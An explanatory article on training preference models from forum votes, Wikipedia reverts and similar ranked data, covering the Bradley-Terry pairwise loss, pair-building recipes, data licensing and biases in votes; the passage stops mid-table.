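# Training preference models on votes, edits and other ranked data

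## What a preference model is and where ranked data enters its training

A preference model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number estimating how good people would find the response. Much of the literature calls it a reward model. Developers use the scores to steer another language model towards answers that people prefer. They train the preference model on ranked pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt with a label on the better one. Paid judges produce these pairs slowly. Visitors to public websites have produced millions more by voting on answers and comments and by undoing bad edits.

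### From predicting text to ranking it

Every preference model begins as an ordinary language model. In pretraining, a neural network processes a very large body of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Training adjusts the network's weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The resulting model continues text well but is not yet a useful assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from the pretrained-only version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which was made by training Llama 3.1 405B further, answers the same prompt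 in two sentences.

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular purpose. If the dataset consists of questions with well-written answers, the same next-token training turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually follows. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses to a prompt. The preference model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert explains that fine-tuning on examples corrects a model token by token towards one particular text, whereas RLHF works on whole responses and also teaches the policy which kinds of response to avoid.

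Direct preference optimization, a method from 2023, trains the policy directly on ranked pairs, without a separate preference model. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers now often reward the policy for passing the check. Preference models matter most where nobody can write such a program. Lambert describes preference training as mainly affecting style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

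### One number from the last token

A language model turns each input token into a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and the model's last layer converts that list into probabilities for the next token. To make a preference model, a developer replaces this last layer or adds a second one beside it. The new layer multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the score. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of preference models trained on forum votes, describes this arrangement, which is also the default in Lambert's textbook.

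The layer takes the hidden state of the final token because these networks process text from left to right, and only the final token's state can depend on the whole prompt and response.

The largest model Anthropic trained for *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) has 52 billion parameters and hidden states of 8,192 numbers, so a single linear layer added on top to output a score needs only about 8,192 weights. Nearly everything such a model can detect in a text, such as a factual error or a rude tone, has to come from the network underneath, which preference training normally adjusts too.

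### The Bradley-Terry model and the pairwise loss

People rarely give consistent marks out of ten, and two people may mark the same text differently. Comparing texts is often easier and more reliable (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Training on comparisons requires a rule that uses the scores of two texts to predict which one a judge will pick, and nearly all preference models take that rule from the Bradley-Terry model. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized it in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, 2026).

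The model gives each contestant a positive strength g. The probability that contestant i beats contestant j is i's share of their combined strength:

P(i beats j) = g_i / (g_i + g_j)

Now write each strength as the exponential of a score, g = exp(r), which lets the score be any number, positive or negative. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r_i) gives

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_j − r_i))

Only the difference between the two scores is left. In a preference model the contestants are two responses to one prompt, and the network computes r from the text. Training looks for weights under which the recorded labels are as probable as possible. That is the same as minimizing the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each label, so the loss for one ranked pair is

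loss = log(1 + exp(r_worse − r_better))

This is the pairwise loss, and training averages it over all pairs in a batch. Askell and colleagues used it in this form in 2021, and *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) still uses it.

Suppose a preference model gives one answer a score of 1.2 and another 0.2. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a judge prefers the first answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. If the label marks the first answer as better, the loss is −log(0.73), or 0.31. If it marks the second as better, the loss is −log(0.27), or 1.31.

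| Score gap | Predicted preference for the higher-scored text | Loss if the label agrees | Loss if the label is the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

A label that contradicts the model's ranking adds more loss than one that agrees with it, and the difference equals the gap between the two scores. Confident errors therefore add a lot of loss. One contrary label at a gap of 4 adds about as much as thirteen agreeing labels at a gap of 1. The correction from any single pair is limited, because the slope of the loss equals the probability the model assigned to the outcome that did not occur, which cannot exceed 1. At a gap of 1, that slope is 0.27 for an agreeing label, which moves the scores apart, and 0.73 for a contrary label, which moves them together.

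Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the model's predictions or its loss. If scores of 1.2 and 0.2 both rise by 5, to 6.2 and 5.2, the gap is still 1, the prediction is still 73%, and the loss is still 0.31. The constant can also differ between prompts, because the training data only compares answers to the same prompt. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) points out that a score of 0.8 therefore has no stable meaning across prompts, or across successive versions of the same model. A user can compare the scores of two answers to one question, but can't conclude from scores alone that an answer about sourdough was better than an answer about tax law.

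The size of the unit, by contrast, has a fixed meaning, because each extra point of gap between two scores multiplies the predicted odds by about 2.7. Doubling every score would turn a gap of 1 into a gap of 2 and a prediction of 73% into one of 88%.

### Why comparisons can yield a scale

Comparisons can show how much better one text is than another because readers disagree. If every reader ranked every text identically, comparisons would give the order of the texts but not the distances between them. Suppose instead that 73 readers in 100 prefer answer A to answer B, and 73 in 100 prefer B to C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each of those rates corresponds to a score gap of 1 point, so A scores 2 points above C. The model therefore predicts that 88 readers in 100 would choose A over C, even if nobody has compared the two.

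Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out the assumptions about judges that this requires. They assume that each response has a fixed worth, and that each judge adds a personal bias to each response and picks the one with the larger total. If the difference between a judge's two biases follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution, then the Bradley-Terry formula gives exactly the share of judges who choose the first response. A normal distribution would give a slightly different curve, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927.

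Unlike a chess player, who plays many games, a text in a typical preference dataset appears in only one comparison. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of anonymous language models. Its 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model, which is ample for estimating 130 scores. If each text in a preference dataset had its own independently fitted score, the best fit to a single result would be an infinite gap between the two texts' scores, and a new text would have no score at all.

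Preference models avoid this because one network computes the scores for all texts, rather than estimating each score separately. Evidence about one answer therefore also informs the scores of similar answers, including those no judge has seen. Statisticians had used the same method since the 1970s to rate new teams from facts about their line-up. Sun and colleagues prove, under assumptions about how smoothly worth varies with the text, that the network's predictions approach the true preference rates as the number of comparisons grows.

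The guarantee depends on the data following the Bradley-Terry model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) reviews many results showing that fitting recovers the true parameters when they do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practitioners' handbook, lists the main conditions: preferences are never circular, a single quantity determines them, and they don't depend on who is judging. These conditions often fail in practice. Fang and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors to show the consequence. If most readers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce the pattern. With n texts, there are n(n−1)/2 separate preference rates but only n−1 independent scores to represent them, so for ten texts, nine scores have to represent 45 rates.

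How much this matters depends on the use. Sun and colleagues point out that choosing the best of several responses requires only the right order, so any training objective that preserves the order would do. The distances matter when someone wants to know how sure the model is. Askell and colleagues found that, on a dataset of ranked summaries, all but the smallest of their preference models were very well calibrated, meaning that judges agreed with the model about as often as it predicted. They measured this on summaries of the same kind as those in training, so the result does not extend to unfamiliar text.

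### What imitation leaves out

Training a language model to imitate the good examples in ranked data is simpler than using the ranking, but it discards much of the information in the data. If a question has five answers of clearly different quality, a developer can train on only the best one, which uses a single text, or on all five, which teaches the model to write the worst answer as readily as the best. Askell and colleagues describe this as a choice between a small dataset and a mediocre one. Ranked pairs avoid that choice because the same five answers yield ten comparisons, and the poor answers show what readers mark down.

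Askell and colleagues tested how much this helps by training models of between 13 million and 52 billion parameters in two ways on the same data. One version of each model learned to imitate the better text of each pair. The other learned, through the pairwise loss, to score the better text above the worse one. To compare the two versions, the researchers also needed choices from the imitation models, so they calculated the average log-probability per token that each model gave to the two texts and counted the text with the higher average as its choice.

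Preference modelling won clearly on three tasks where quality is a matter of degree:

- Learn to Summarize, a set of article summaries that trained workers had ranked in pairs, with 64,000 pairs for training and 29,000 for testing
- HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a described event
- Utilitarianism, a test in which the model judges which of two similar scenarios is more pleasant for the person in it

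On these tasks, the advantage over imitation also tended to grow with model size. The advantage nearly disappeared on tasks with a right and a wrong answer. For code, the researchers collected about 500,000 Python functions from public repositories, had their models write new versions, and ran the functions' own tests on them. They then checked whether the top-ranked version in a batch was correct. Ranking by imitation and ranking by score did about equally well. The same was true on Lambada, where a model supplies the last word of a passage, and on four tests of moral judgment with yes-or-no labels.

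The pattern fits the explanation, since imitating correct answers loses little when they are all equally good. But the result for code may be partly due to a strong baseline, because the code models had already been trained on a lot of Python before the experiment. Askell and colleagues compare their finding with work from the same year on mathematics problems, in which a model trained to recognize correct solutions gained more from additional data than an imitator did. That work had only thousands of training problems. The line between the two groups of tasks is also less firm than it looks, because code that passes its tests can still vary in quality.

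These results are from 2021, on models far smaller than today's leading ones, and three ranked tasks are not much evidence for a general law. They do support the narrower claim that comparison had an advantage when answers differed by degree. This matters for votes and edits because the popularity of a forum answer is also a matter of degree.

### Three stages of training

Good ranked pairs are expensive. *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) identifies the cost of collecting human judgments as the main obstacle to better preference models, and Lambert puts the data budgets for RLHF at between $100,000 and $1 million, more than most open research groups can spend. Quality is also a problem. When Askell and colleagues had crowd workers compare a 13-billion-parameter model with a 52-billion-parameter one, the workers chose the larger in only about 55% of cases. The researchers attributed this to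 brief instructions and an incentive to finish quickly, not to the models being nearly equal. They inferred that telling strong models apart takes better-trained judges, who presumably cost more.

Their remedy was to put a stage of training on free data ahead of the expensive one. The full sequence has three stages.

1. Language-model pretraining on ordinary text. Their models trained on 400 billion tokens, mostly from web pages and books, with no judgments of quality attached.
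2. Preference pretraining on ranked pairs from public sources. Askell and colleagues drew on votes at Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and at the discussion site Reddit, and on Wikipedia edits that reversed suspected vandalism. Each dataset ran to millions of pairs.
3. Preference fine-tuning on comparisons that match the intended use, such as ranked summaries or ranked replies from an assistant. These datasets typically hold thousands to tens of thousands of pairs.

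Ranked data enters training at the second and third stages. These stages differ only in whose preferences the labels record. Both use the pairwise loss and the same score layer, so a developer can carry the whole model over from one to the next.

The middle stage assumes that clear, correct and relevant answers win votes on most subjects. People who vote on forum answers about Python or plumbing have never seen the chatbot replies that the finished model will score. But if the assumption holds, a model can learn to recognize those qualities from forum data and need the costly comparisons only for the particulars of its eventual task. If voters mostly reward something else, such as being first to reply, the model will learn that instead. Askell and colleagues found that preference pretraining reduced the number of fine-tuning pairs that large models needed, even when the pretraining and fine-tuning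 datasets had little in common.

Few others followed up on the idea at scale until Wang and colleagues, at the Chinese company Alibaba, trained on about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange. They too turned to forums because hand-labelled data could not grow fast enough. There are other inexpensive sources of pairs besides public votes. Language models now label many preference datasets in place of people, and *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* describes a method with no labels at all, which treats the true continuation of a web text as the better response and a continuation taken from another text as the worse one. These pairs cost almost nothing, but they record only which passage continues a given text, whereas a vote records that a reader approved of what was written.

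## Turning votes and edits into scores and ranked pairs

Stack Exchange and Reddit publish answers and comments with vote totals, and Wikipedia publishes past versions of its pages, but none of these sites publishes ranked pairs. To use this material for preference pretraining, researchers have to choose which two texts to compare and decide which one counts as better. Two reasonable rules for doing this can give opposite labels to the same two answers.

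### Vote scores on Stack Exchange

Any number of people can answer a question on Stack Exchange. Readers vote the answers up or down, and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. An answer's net votes are its upvotes minus its downvotes.

Askell and colleagues turned these records into one whole number per answer, its vote score, which is separate from the score that a preference model later outputs. They calculated it as follows:

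1. Add 1 to the answer's net votes and take the base-2 logarithm, which rises by 1 each time its input doubles.
2. Round the result to the nearest whole number.
3. Add 1 if the asker accepted the answer.
4. If the net votes are negative, ignore the other steps and use −1.

The description calls the input "upvotes" but allows negative values, so the term must mean net votes. The last step is needed because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm.

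Suppose a question has five answers:

| Answer | Net votes | Accepted? | log2(1 + net votes) | Vote score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | yes | 4.39, rounded to 4 | 5 |
| B | 6 | no | 2.81, rounded to 3 | 3 |
| C | 5 | no | 2.58, rounded to 3 | 3 |
| D | 0 | no | 0 | 0 |
| E | −2 | no | none | −1 |

Askell and colleagues then sampled two answers with different vote scores and labelled the higher-scoring one as better. The five answers make ten possible pairs, but B and C tie at 3, which leaves nine to draw from. The researchers skipped any question that had no two answers with different vote scores. Each text in a pair consisted of the question followed by one of the answers. This produced 5.8 million pairs for training and 59,000 for testing.

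The recipe compares only answers to the same question, so it doesn't matter that some questions attract far more readers than others. Twenty votes may be a poor result on a famous question but an excellent one on an obscure question.

For WorldPM, Wang and colleagues used a simpler rule. They added one to an answer's net votes if it was accepted, then treated any difference between two totals as a preference. The five answers above then have totals of 21, 6, 5, 0 and −2. These all differ, so all ten pairs are available, including B over C. They collected as many Stack Exchange posts as they could and obtained about 15 million pairs containing roughly 30 billion tokens, or about 2,000 tokens per pair.

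### What the logarithm and the rounding discard

Rounding sorts answers into bands, and answers in the same band tie unless one of them was the accepted answer. The bands get wider as votes increase:

| Vote score without acceptance | Net votes |
|---|---|
| −1 | below 0 |
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 to 4 |
| 3 | 5 to 10 |
| 4 | 11 to 21 |
| 5 | 22 to 44 |
| 6 | 45 to 89 |

The recipe therefore discards many pairs in which two popular answers differ by only a few votes. It also discards some pairs with wide gaps, because an answer with 44 votes gets the same score as one with 22, and an answer at −15 gets the same score as one at −1. At the edge of a band, a difference of one vote is enough to form a pair, so answers with 4 and 5 votes are paired even though answers with 5 and 10 are not.

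The two rules also weight acceptance very differently. In the 2021 recipe, acceptance adds 1 on a logarithmic scale, about as much as doubling the votes. In WorldPM, it counts as one vote. Suppose an accepted answer has 5 net votes and an unaccepted answer has 10. The 2021 recipe scores them 4 and 3, so the accepted answer is labeled better. WorldPM's rule scores them 6 and 10, so the unaccepted answer is labeled better.

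Either treatment is defensible. The asker knows whether an answer solved the original problem, which later readers may not. But the asker is one person and may accept the first answer that works, whereas people with similar problems can keep voting for years. The two rules can differ only on pairs that include an accepted answer, and they rank those pairs the same way when that answer also has the most votes.

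### One label per pair

The pairwise loss depends on which text in a pair ranked higher, not on the size of the vote gap. A pair of answers with 500 votes and 0 votes produces the same loss as a pair with 6 and 5 if the preference model scores the better answer higher by the same margin in both.

The logarithm by itself therefore has no effect on the labels, because any formula that rises with net votes would put the answers in the same order. The logarithm matters only through the rounding, which creates ties, and through the bonus for acceptance.

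A preference model can still infer distances from how often answers of a certain kind win. But a score gap learned from vote totals means something different from one learned from individual judgments. Suppose 60% of readers prefer answer A to answer B, and 100 voters each independently choose one of the two. A will then get more votes about 97% of the time. A model trained on individual judgments would learn a preference rate of 60% for such answers, while one trained on vote totals would learn a rate of about 97%. The higher figure estimates how likely one answer is to get more votes than the other, and is a poor guide to how many readers disagreed.

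Researchers who want to keep the size of the vote gap need a different loss. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, trained on 905,000 Stack Exchange posts with a margin loss:

loss = max(0, λ − (r_better − r_worse))

The margin λ is the score gap that the model has to reach before the loss falls to zero. Rosset and colleagues set λ to the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' votes, and found that this worked best of the margins they tried. For answers with 20 and 6 votes the margin is 0.52, for answers with 6 and 5 it is 0.08, and for answers with 500 and 5 it is 2. The model thus has to score an answer well above one with far fewer votes, but can give answers with similar totals similar scores. The ratio makes sense only when both totals are positive, so answers D and E in the example would need separate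 treatment.

They were also stricter about which questions to use. A question needed at least two answers, at least one of them with a positive total, and at least one pair in which one answer had 30% more votes than the other. The example question qualifies, but B and C alone would not have been enough, because 6 is only 20% more than 5.

*VPO* (2024) describes a way to train a policy directly on vote counts. Wang and colleagues found little difference in how well pairs with narrow and wide gaps work for training.

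### Reddit threads and Wikipedia reverts

Reddit is a collection of forums called subreddits, each with its own topic. Members comment on a post and reply to one another's comments, so discussions branch. Askell and colleagues took their data from Pushshift, an archive of Reddit posts and comments. For each post, they sampled two sequences of comments that differed only in the last comment, and labelled the sequence whose last comment had more upvotes as better.

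For example, a post might ask how to start cooking, and a commenter might recommend a book. If two people reply to the recommendation, both sequences contain the post and the recommendation, and each ends with one of the replies. The preference model has to score each reply as part of a conversation, whereas a Stack Exchange answer usually responds directly to the question.

The researchers restricted the data to about 50 subreddits that they believed had the best content, including askscience, AskHistorians, personalfinance and WritingPrompts. They excluded deleted comments and comments by bots. They left out AmItheAsshole, a subreddit where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour, because it overlaps with a test of moral judgment that they used later. This produced 1.1 million training pairs and 11,000 test pairs. They did not round the votes into bands as they had for Stack Exchange,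 so a difference of one upvote could decide a pair.

Wikipedia has no votes on its text, but it keeps the full edit history of every page, and editors often add a short note explaining an edit. Askell and colleagues searched these notes for edits that reversed "suspected vandalism", such as misleading, false or irrelevant changes. They built the pairs in this way:

1. Take the page as it stood just before the reversal, with the suspected vandalism in it, and just after, with the earlier text restored.
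2. Keep only the sections that the edit changed, which makes the texts much shorter.
3. Remove links, citations, data tables and image placeholders, and drop sections such as bibliographies.
4. Make one pair for each remaining section and label the restored version as better.

The two texts in a pair can differ by a single digit, as when someone changes a town's founding date from 1286 to 1986 and an editor changes it back. The page title and section title serve as the prompt. This method produced 1.4 million training pairs and 14,000 test pairs.

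Each of these labels records one editor's preference for a text over a version the editor thought someone had spoiled, rather than the text's popularity. The pairs can therefore teach a model to notice damage, including factual errors, but few of them compare two honest attempts at the same task. No one confirmed that every suspected edit was vandalism, so some of the versions labeled worse may have been legitimate edits.

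| Source | Text labelled better | Training pairs | Share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | Answer with the higher vote score | 5.8 million | 70% |
| Reddit | Sequence whose last comment has more upvotes | 1.1 million | 13% |
| Wikipedia | Section after the reversal | 1.4 million | 17% |

Askell and colleagues also trained models on all three sources together. They went through each dataset once, so each source's share of the mixture depended on how many pairs its recipe produced. Stack Exchange dominates the mixture because it supplied the most pairs.

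### Using posting times: the Stanford Human Preferences data

Early comments have an advantage in a vote because they are visible for longer. One may beat a later comment simply because more people saw it. The 2021 Reddit recipe does not adjust for this.

For the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), researchers used posting times to remove the advantage that earlier comments get from having more time to collect votes. They counted one comment as better than another only if it was posted later and had a higher vote total.

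Suppose someone posts a question at 9:00 and three people comment:

| Comment | Posted at | Points |
|---|---|---|
| P | 9:10 | 40 |
| Q | 11:00 | 65 |
| R | 14:00 | 12 |

Q forms a pair with P because Q came later and still has more points. P and R do not form a pair because P was on the page for almost five hours before R appeared, so its lead in points could be due to quality or exposure. Q and R do not form a pair either, for the same reason. A rule based on points alone would have produced three pairs instead of one.

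Under this rule, the earliest comment on a post can only be the worse text in a pair, and the latest can only be the better one. An excellent first comment therefore never appears as a good example, even if no later comment outscores it. Later commenters can also read and correct earlier comments, so a model trained on these pairs may learn to favour responses that correct others. The rule removes the advantage of early posting from the labels, but it does not produce a random sample of good and bad comments.

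An error in Stanford's documentation could mislead anyone rebuilding the dataset. Its numbered list of conditions requires the better comment to have been written "no later than" the other, when it should be no earlier than the other. The introduction on the same page states the rule correctly, as does the description of a data field that records how many seconds after the worse comment the better one appeared, which is never negative. *Data Checklist* (2024) repeats the reversed wording, while *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) gives the correct version.

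SHP contains 385,563 pairs from 18 subreddits. The researchers chose forums with at least 100,000 subscribers where posts usually ask a question, readers value helpful replies, and answers rest on something more objective than personal experience. For example, they included askscience but not AskAmericans. The number of pairs varies widely by subreddit. Askengineers provides 62,888 and asksocialscience 3,041, while the two food forums, askculinary and askbaking, together account for a quarter of the dataset.

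The post must also be text written before 2023, never edited and suitable for all ages. It needs at least 10 points, and each comment needs at least 2. A Reddit comment starts with 1 point, so it must have received more upvotes than downvotes. The researchers excluded comments by moderators, deleted users and the original poster, and collected at most 50 comments per post. Fifty comments can form 1,225 pairs, but the conditions on time and points remove many of them.

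Without such a limit, a few crowded discussions would supply much of the data. The same comments would also appear in many pairs, so a model could easily memorize them. Stanford therefore suggests limiting the number of pairs per post as well, and *VPO* describes a maximum of five as the convention. Askell and colleagues avoided the problem on Stack Exchange by sampling one pair per question.

An earlier Reddit dataset, ELI5, contains 270,000 examples with comments and vote totals but does not use posting times. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) cites the correction for visibility as the main difference between ELI5 and SHP. Correcting for time does not make the comments good examples of how an assistant should write. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), language models fine-tuned on SHP performed worse than they had before fine-tuning, in every model family.

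The successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, adds Stack Exchange and is more than twelve times as large, with 4.8 million pairs from 70 subreddits and 59 Stack Exchange sites. It uses the same rule about posting times but sets lower thresholds for Stack Exchange because the moderators there are stricter. It also includes Stack Exchange answers with negative totals, because its creators thought these were usually inaccurate rather than abusive, and therefore useful examples of bad answers.

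### Why most posts yield no pair

A pair needs two answers to the same question with different vote totals, and most questions don't have them. Across the Stack Exchange data that Wang and colleagues collected, most posts had only one reply. Many replies had no votes, so even a question with two answers may not yield a pair. Most replies had fewer than 10 upvotes, and a small number had far more.

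The recipes also discard pairs for different reasons. Suppose a question has only two answers, one with 5 votes and one with 9. The 2021 rule for Stack Exchange scores them as a tie, so it yields no pair. The SHP rule yields a pair only if the answer with 9 votes was posted later. WorldPM's rule yields a pair regardless of which answer was posted first.

As a result, the usable data overrepresents questions that several people answered and that enough readers visited to vote on. A question about a rare fault in an old program may have a single excellent answer with three upvotes, but that answer will never appear in a ranked pair. This loss does not seem to limit what a model learns to popular topics, since Wang and colleagues got similar results when they oversampled Stack Overflow questions with less common topic tags. But they only changed the mix of questions that already had pairs, so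 their experiment can't show what the single-answer questions would have added.

Rosset and colleagues built pairs without comparing votes. They paired each question's own answer with an answer to a related question, and labelled the question's own answer as better. This requires only one answer per question. To find related questions, they converted every question into a list of numbers representing its meaning and took the ten nearest neighbours, excluding any so close that they were probably the same question reworded. They chose the mismatched answers in proportion to their votes, so many were well written and popular. A model therefore couldn't learn to reject them just for being short or badly formatted, and had to learn whether an answer fitted the question.

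Such pairs also supply examples of off-topic answers, which are rare in the vote data. On a standard ranking measure with a maximum of 100, a preference model of about 220 million parameters scored 64 on Stack Exchange questions when trained with these additional pairs, compared with 31 when trained on votes alone. A large improvement was to be expected, because the test mixed misplaced answers of the same kind into each list. Still, the difference shows that the model trained on votes alone had not learned to recognize an answer to the wrong question.

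### Access to the data in 2026

Until 2024, anyone could download Stack Exchange's complete public data from the Internet Archive without an account. According to the *Stack Exchange* page by Archive Team, a volunteer group that preserves websites, the company announced on July 12, 2024 that it would move the files behind a login. Users now have to agree that the data is for projects that "do not include training a large language model (LLM)". The company also reserves the right to refuse future downloads to anyone who passes the file on for that purpose. According to its help page, Stack Exchange posts a new file every quarter in users' account settings, with a box to tick about LLM training.

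A preference model is a language model, so on a plain reading these terms prohibit using the official files for preference pretraining. They make no explicit exception for universities. However, Stack Overflow's *ongoing community data protection* (2024), a statement by the company that runs the network, lists academic research among the legitimate activities that should not be restricted.

In an announcement quoted in *Stack Overflow Changes Data Dump Process*, the company gives commercial pressure on the makers of language models as one reason for the change. Contributors publish their posts under versions of CC BY-SA, a licence that lets anyone reuse text if they give credit and share the result on the same terms. heise online's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI* reports one user's objection that the licence explicitly forbids additional restrictions. People who obtain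 the text elsewhere can therefore cite the licence as an argument for using it, while the tick-box applies to those who download it from the company.

Volunteers continue to publish unofficial copies of Stack Exchange's data. One, *Stack Exchange data dump*, includes posts up to March 31, 2026. The previous release, Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025), is 91.6 gigabytes.

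These copies can include invented posts, because some official files contain them. In *fabricated data in posts xml for multiple all data dumps*, a user describes a database question about SQL Server 2027, a version that does not exist, and a cooking post with an invalid web address. Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump (2025-12-31)* (2026) treats such entries as watermarks, which can reveal where a copy came from. The volunteers behind it report watermarks in the June 2025 file but had found none in the December file when they uploaded it. A handful of false posts would make no measurable difference to millions of ranked pairs, but researchers should remove the known ones.

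Companies can pay for access instead. Stack Overflow advertises its questions and answers, together with "feedback signals from users and moderators", as training material for language models. According to *Stack Data Licensing*, an entry in a catalogue of data licences, Stack Overflow's product page gave a total of more than 83 million questions and answers in May 2026.

Stanford collected SHP through Reddit's API without a separate agreement, under terms that left ownership of comments with their authors and granted a licence to copy and display them. By July 2023, Reddit's terms did not allow comments to be used to train machine-learning models without the rights holders' express permission. The posts in SHP and SHP-2 were collected before that change, but a team building a similar dataset from recent comments would need permission first.

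Language models also put pressure on the supply of new votes. heise online describes people who once searched Stack Overflow for code examples and now often ask ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot. That leaves fewer potential voters, and a new question needs at least two answers and some votes before it can produce a pair. Stack Overflow has banned answers written with ChatGPT since the end of 2022, so newer pairs should still mostly compare human writing, as far as moderators can enforce the ban.

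## Noise and bias in votes

A vote total depends on what readers thought of an answer, but also on who saw it and what surrounded it. Some of the resulting errors are noise, which changes labels at random, for example when only two or three people voted. Others are bias, which pushes labels in a consistent direction, such as towards whichever answer appeared first. Training on more pairs of answers reduces the effect of noise but does not correct bias.

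To see why, suppose random errors reverse a share ε of all labels, whatever the texts contain. If readers really prefer the better answer at a rate p, the recorded labels favour it at the rate

ε + (1 − 2ε)p

If readers prefer the better answer 88% of the time (p) and errors reverse 20% of the votes (ε), the recorded rate is 73%. A preference model trained on these labels learns a score gap of 1 point instead of the true 2, but it still ranks the better answer higher. The ranking stays correct as long as errors reverse fewer than half of the labels. Learning it takes more pairs, though, and the smaller gap makes readers appear to agree less than they do.

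Unlike random noise, bias does not average out as the model trains on more pairs. If early answers win because they are early, and early answers also tend to be short, the model learns to favour short answers.

### Time on display

On Math Stack Exchange, posting order predicts which of two answers gets more votes far better than length does. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, compared 411,604 pairs of answers to the same question. The earlier answer had the higher vote total in 67.3% of pairs, and the longer answer in only 52.9%. When the totals differed by at least five votes, the earlier answer had the higher total in 76.4% of pairs.

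These figures are observational, so they don't show how much of the advantage is due to exposure. People who know a subject well may also answer faster. However, posting order predicts the winner even better when the vote gap is wide, which undermines the idea that a wide gap makes a label cleaner.

The Stanford Human Preferences data (SHP) keeps a pair only if the later text won. That timestamp rule would keep only about a third of these 411,604 pairs, or roughly 135,000. For their own Math Stack Exchange dataset, Spangher and colleagues instead matched good and bad answers on their position among the question's answers and on the three-year period in which they appeared. Matching keeps excellent early answers as good examples, which the timestamp rule never does.

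Position on the page adds to the effect of time. When a site sorts answers by votes, the leading answer moves to the top, where more people read it and vote for it. A late answer usually starts further down and has to overtake the earlier ones to reach the top.

### Earlier votes

Readers can also see how others have voted. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested the effect of this in *Social Influence Bias* (2013), a randomized experiment covering 101,281 comments on a social news website. They randomly gave some new comments a single upvote and others a single downvote, and left the rest alone.

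The planted upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment. If 50 viewers in 1,000 would otherwise have upvoted it, 66 would do so after the planted vote. The effect accumulated, and comments with a planted upvote ended with ratings 25% higher on average. A planted downvote did not produce a matching decline, because other readers tended to correct it.

An effect of this size could reverse the ranking of two answers with close vote counts. An answer that would have finished with 8 votes, behind a rival with 9, would instead finish with 10. The effect would not change the order of two answers with 40 and 12 votes. It also varied by topic, so the figures for news comments may not hold for answers about Python.

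The first vote's influence on later voters adds noise when that vote is due to chance, but amplifies a bias when it is due to something readers notice before they judge the content, such as a well-known name or a striking first line.

### Length, standing and humour

Longer answers on Stack Exchange get slightly more votes. Wang and colleagues found only a weak positive correlation between length and upvotes in the data they collected for WorldPM, and a fairly even spread of lengths at each vote level. They suggest that longer answers reflect more effort. If so, some of the correlation reflects quality rather than bias. Trained models, however, give length more weight than the voters did.

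Votes are also only weakly linked to the qualities one would hope they reflect. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) analysed votes from the askacademia subreddit in SHP-2, Stanford's larger successor to SHP. It scored each quality by the share of pairs in which the winning comment had more of it, minus the share in which the winner had less. Answering the core question scored 0.248, and adding helpful information scored 0.193. In a set of human-rated summaries of Reddit posts, matching the intent of the original scored 0.596. SHP-2 already applies the timestamp rule, so an early start cannot explain the weak link. However, GPT-4o judged most of these qualities, and its mistakes would also weaken the measured link.

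An author's standing is harder to separate from quality. Spangher and colleagues give an example from mathlib, a shared library of computer-checked mathematics. Maintainers accepted 94% of the changes that project members proposed and 28% of those from outsiders. These are decisions about code rather than votes, and members probably submit better work. But the copyright notices in the texts named the contributors, and those names were among the strongest predictors of acceptance until the researchers removed them. Stack Exchange shows an author's reputation points beside each answer. Even without the points as input, a preference model can learn the habits of high-reputation authors.

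Humour is a bias only in forums where readers came for something else. On the subreddit r/Jokes, voters are judging the humour itself. Spangher and colleagues found that written criteria, such as misdirection and how shareable a joke is, accounted for about 85% of what could be predicted about upvotes there. If jokes also win votes in a forum about science or personal finance, a preference model trained on those votes will probably learn to reward them. SHP's choice of subreddits reduces this risk but does not measure it.

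Popularity can even change an answer's text. In the Math Stack Exchange data, the words "added" and "edit" were signs of a successful answer. People add these notes after publishing an answer, often after votes have come in, so the notes can reflect attention it had already received. Anyone building ranked pairs can remove the notes or use the first published version of each answer.

The timestamp rule deals with only part of this:

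| Influence on votes | What the timestamp rule does |
|---|---|
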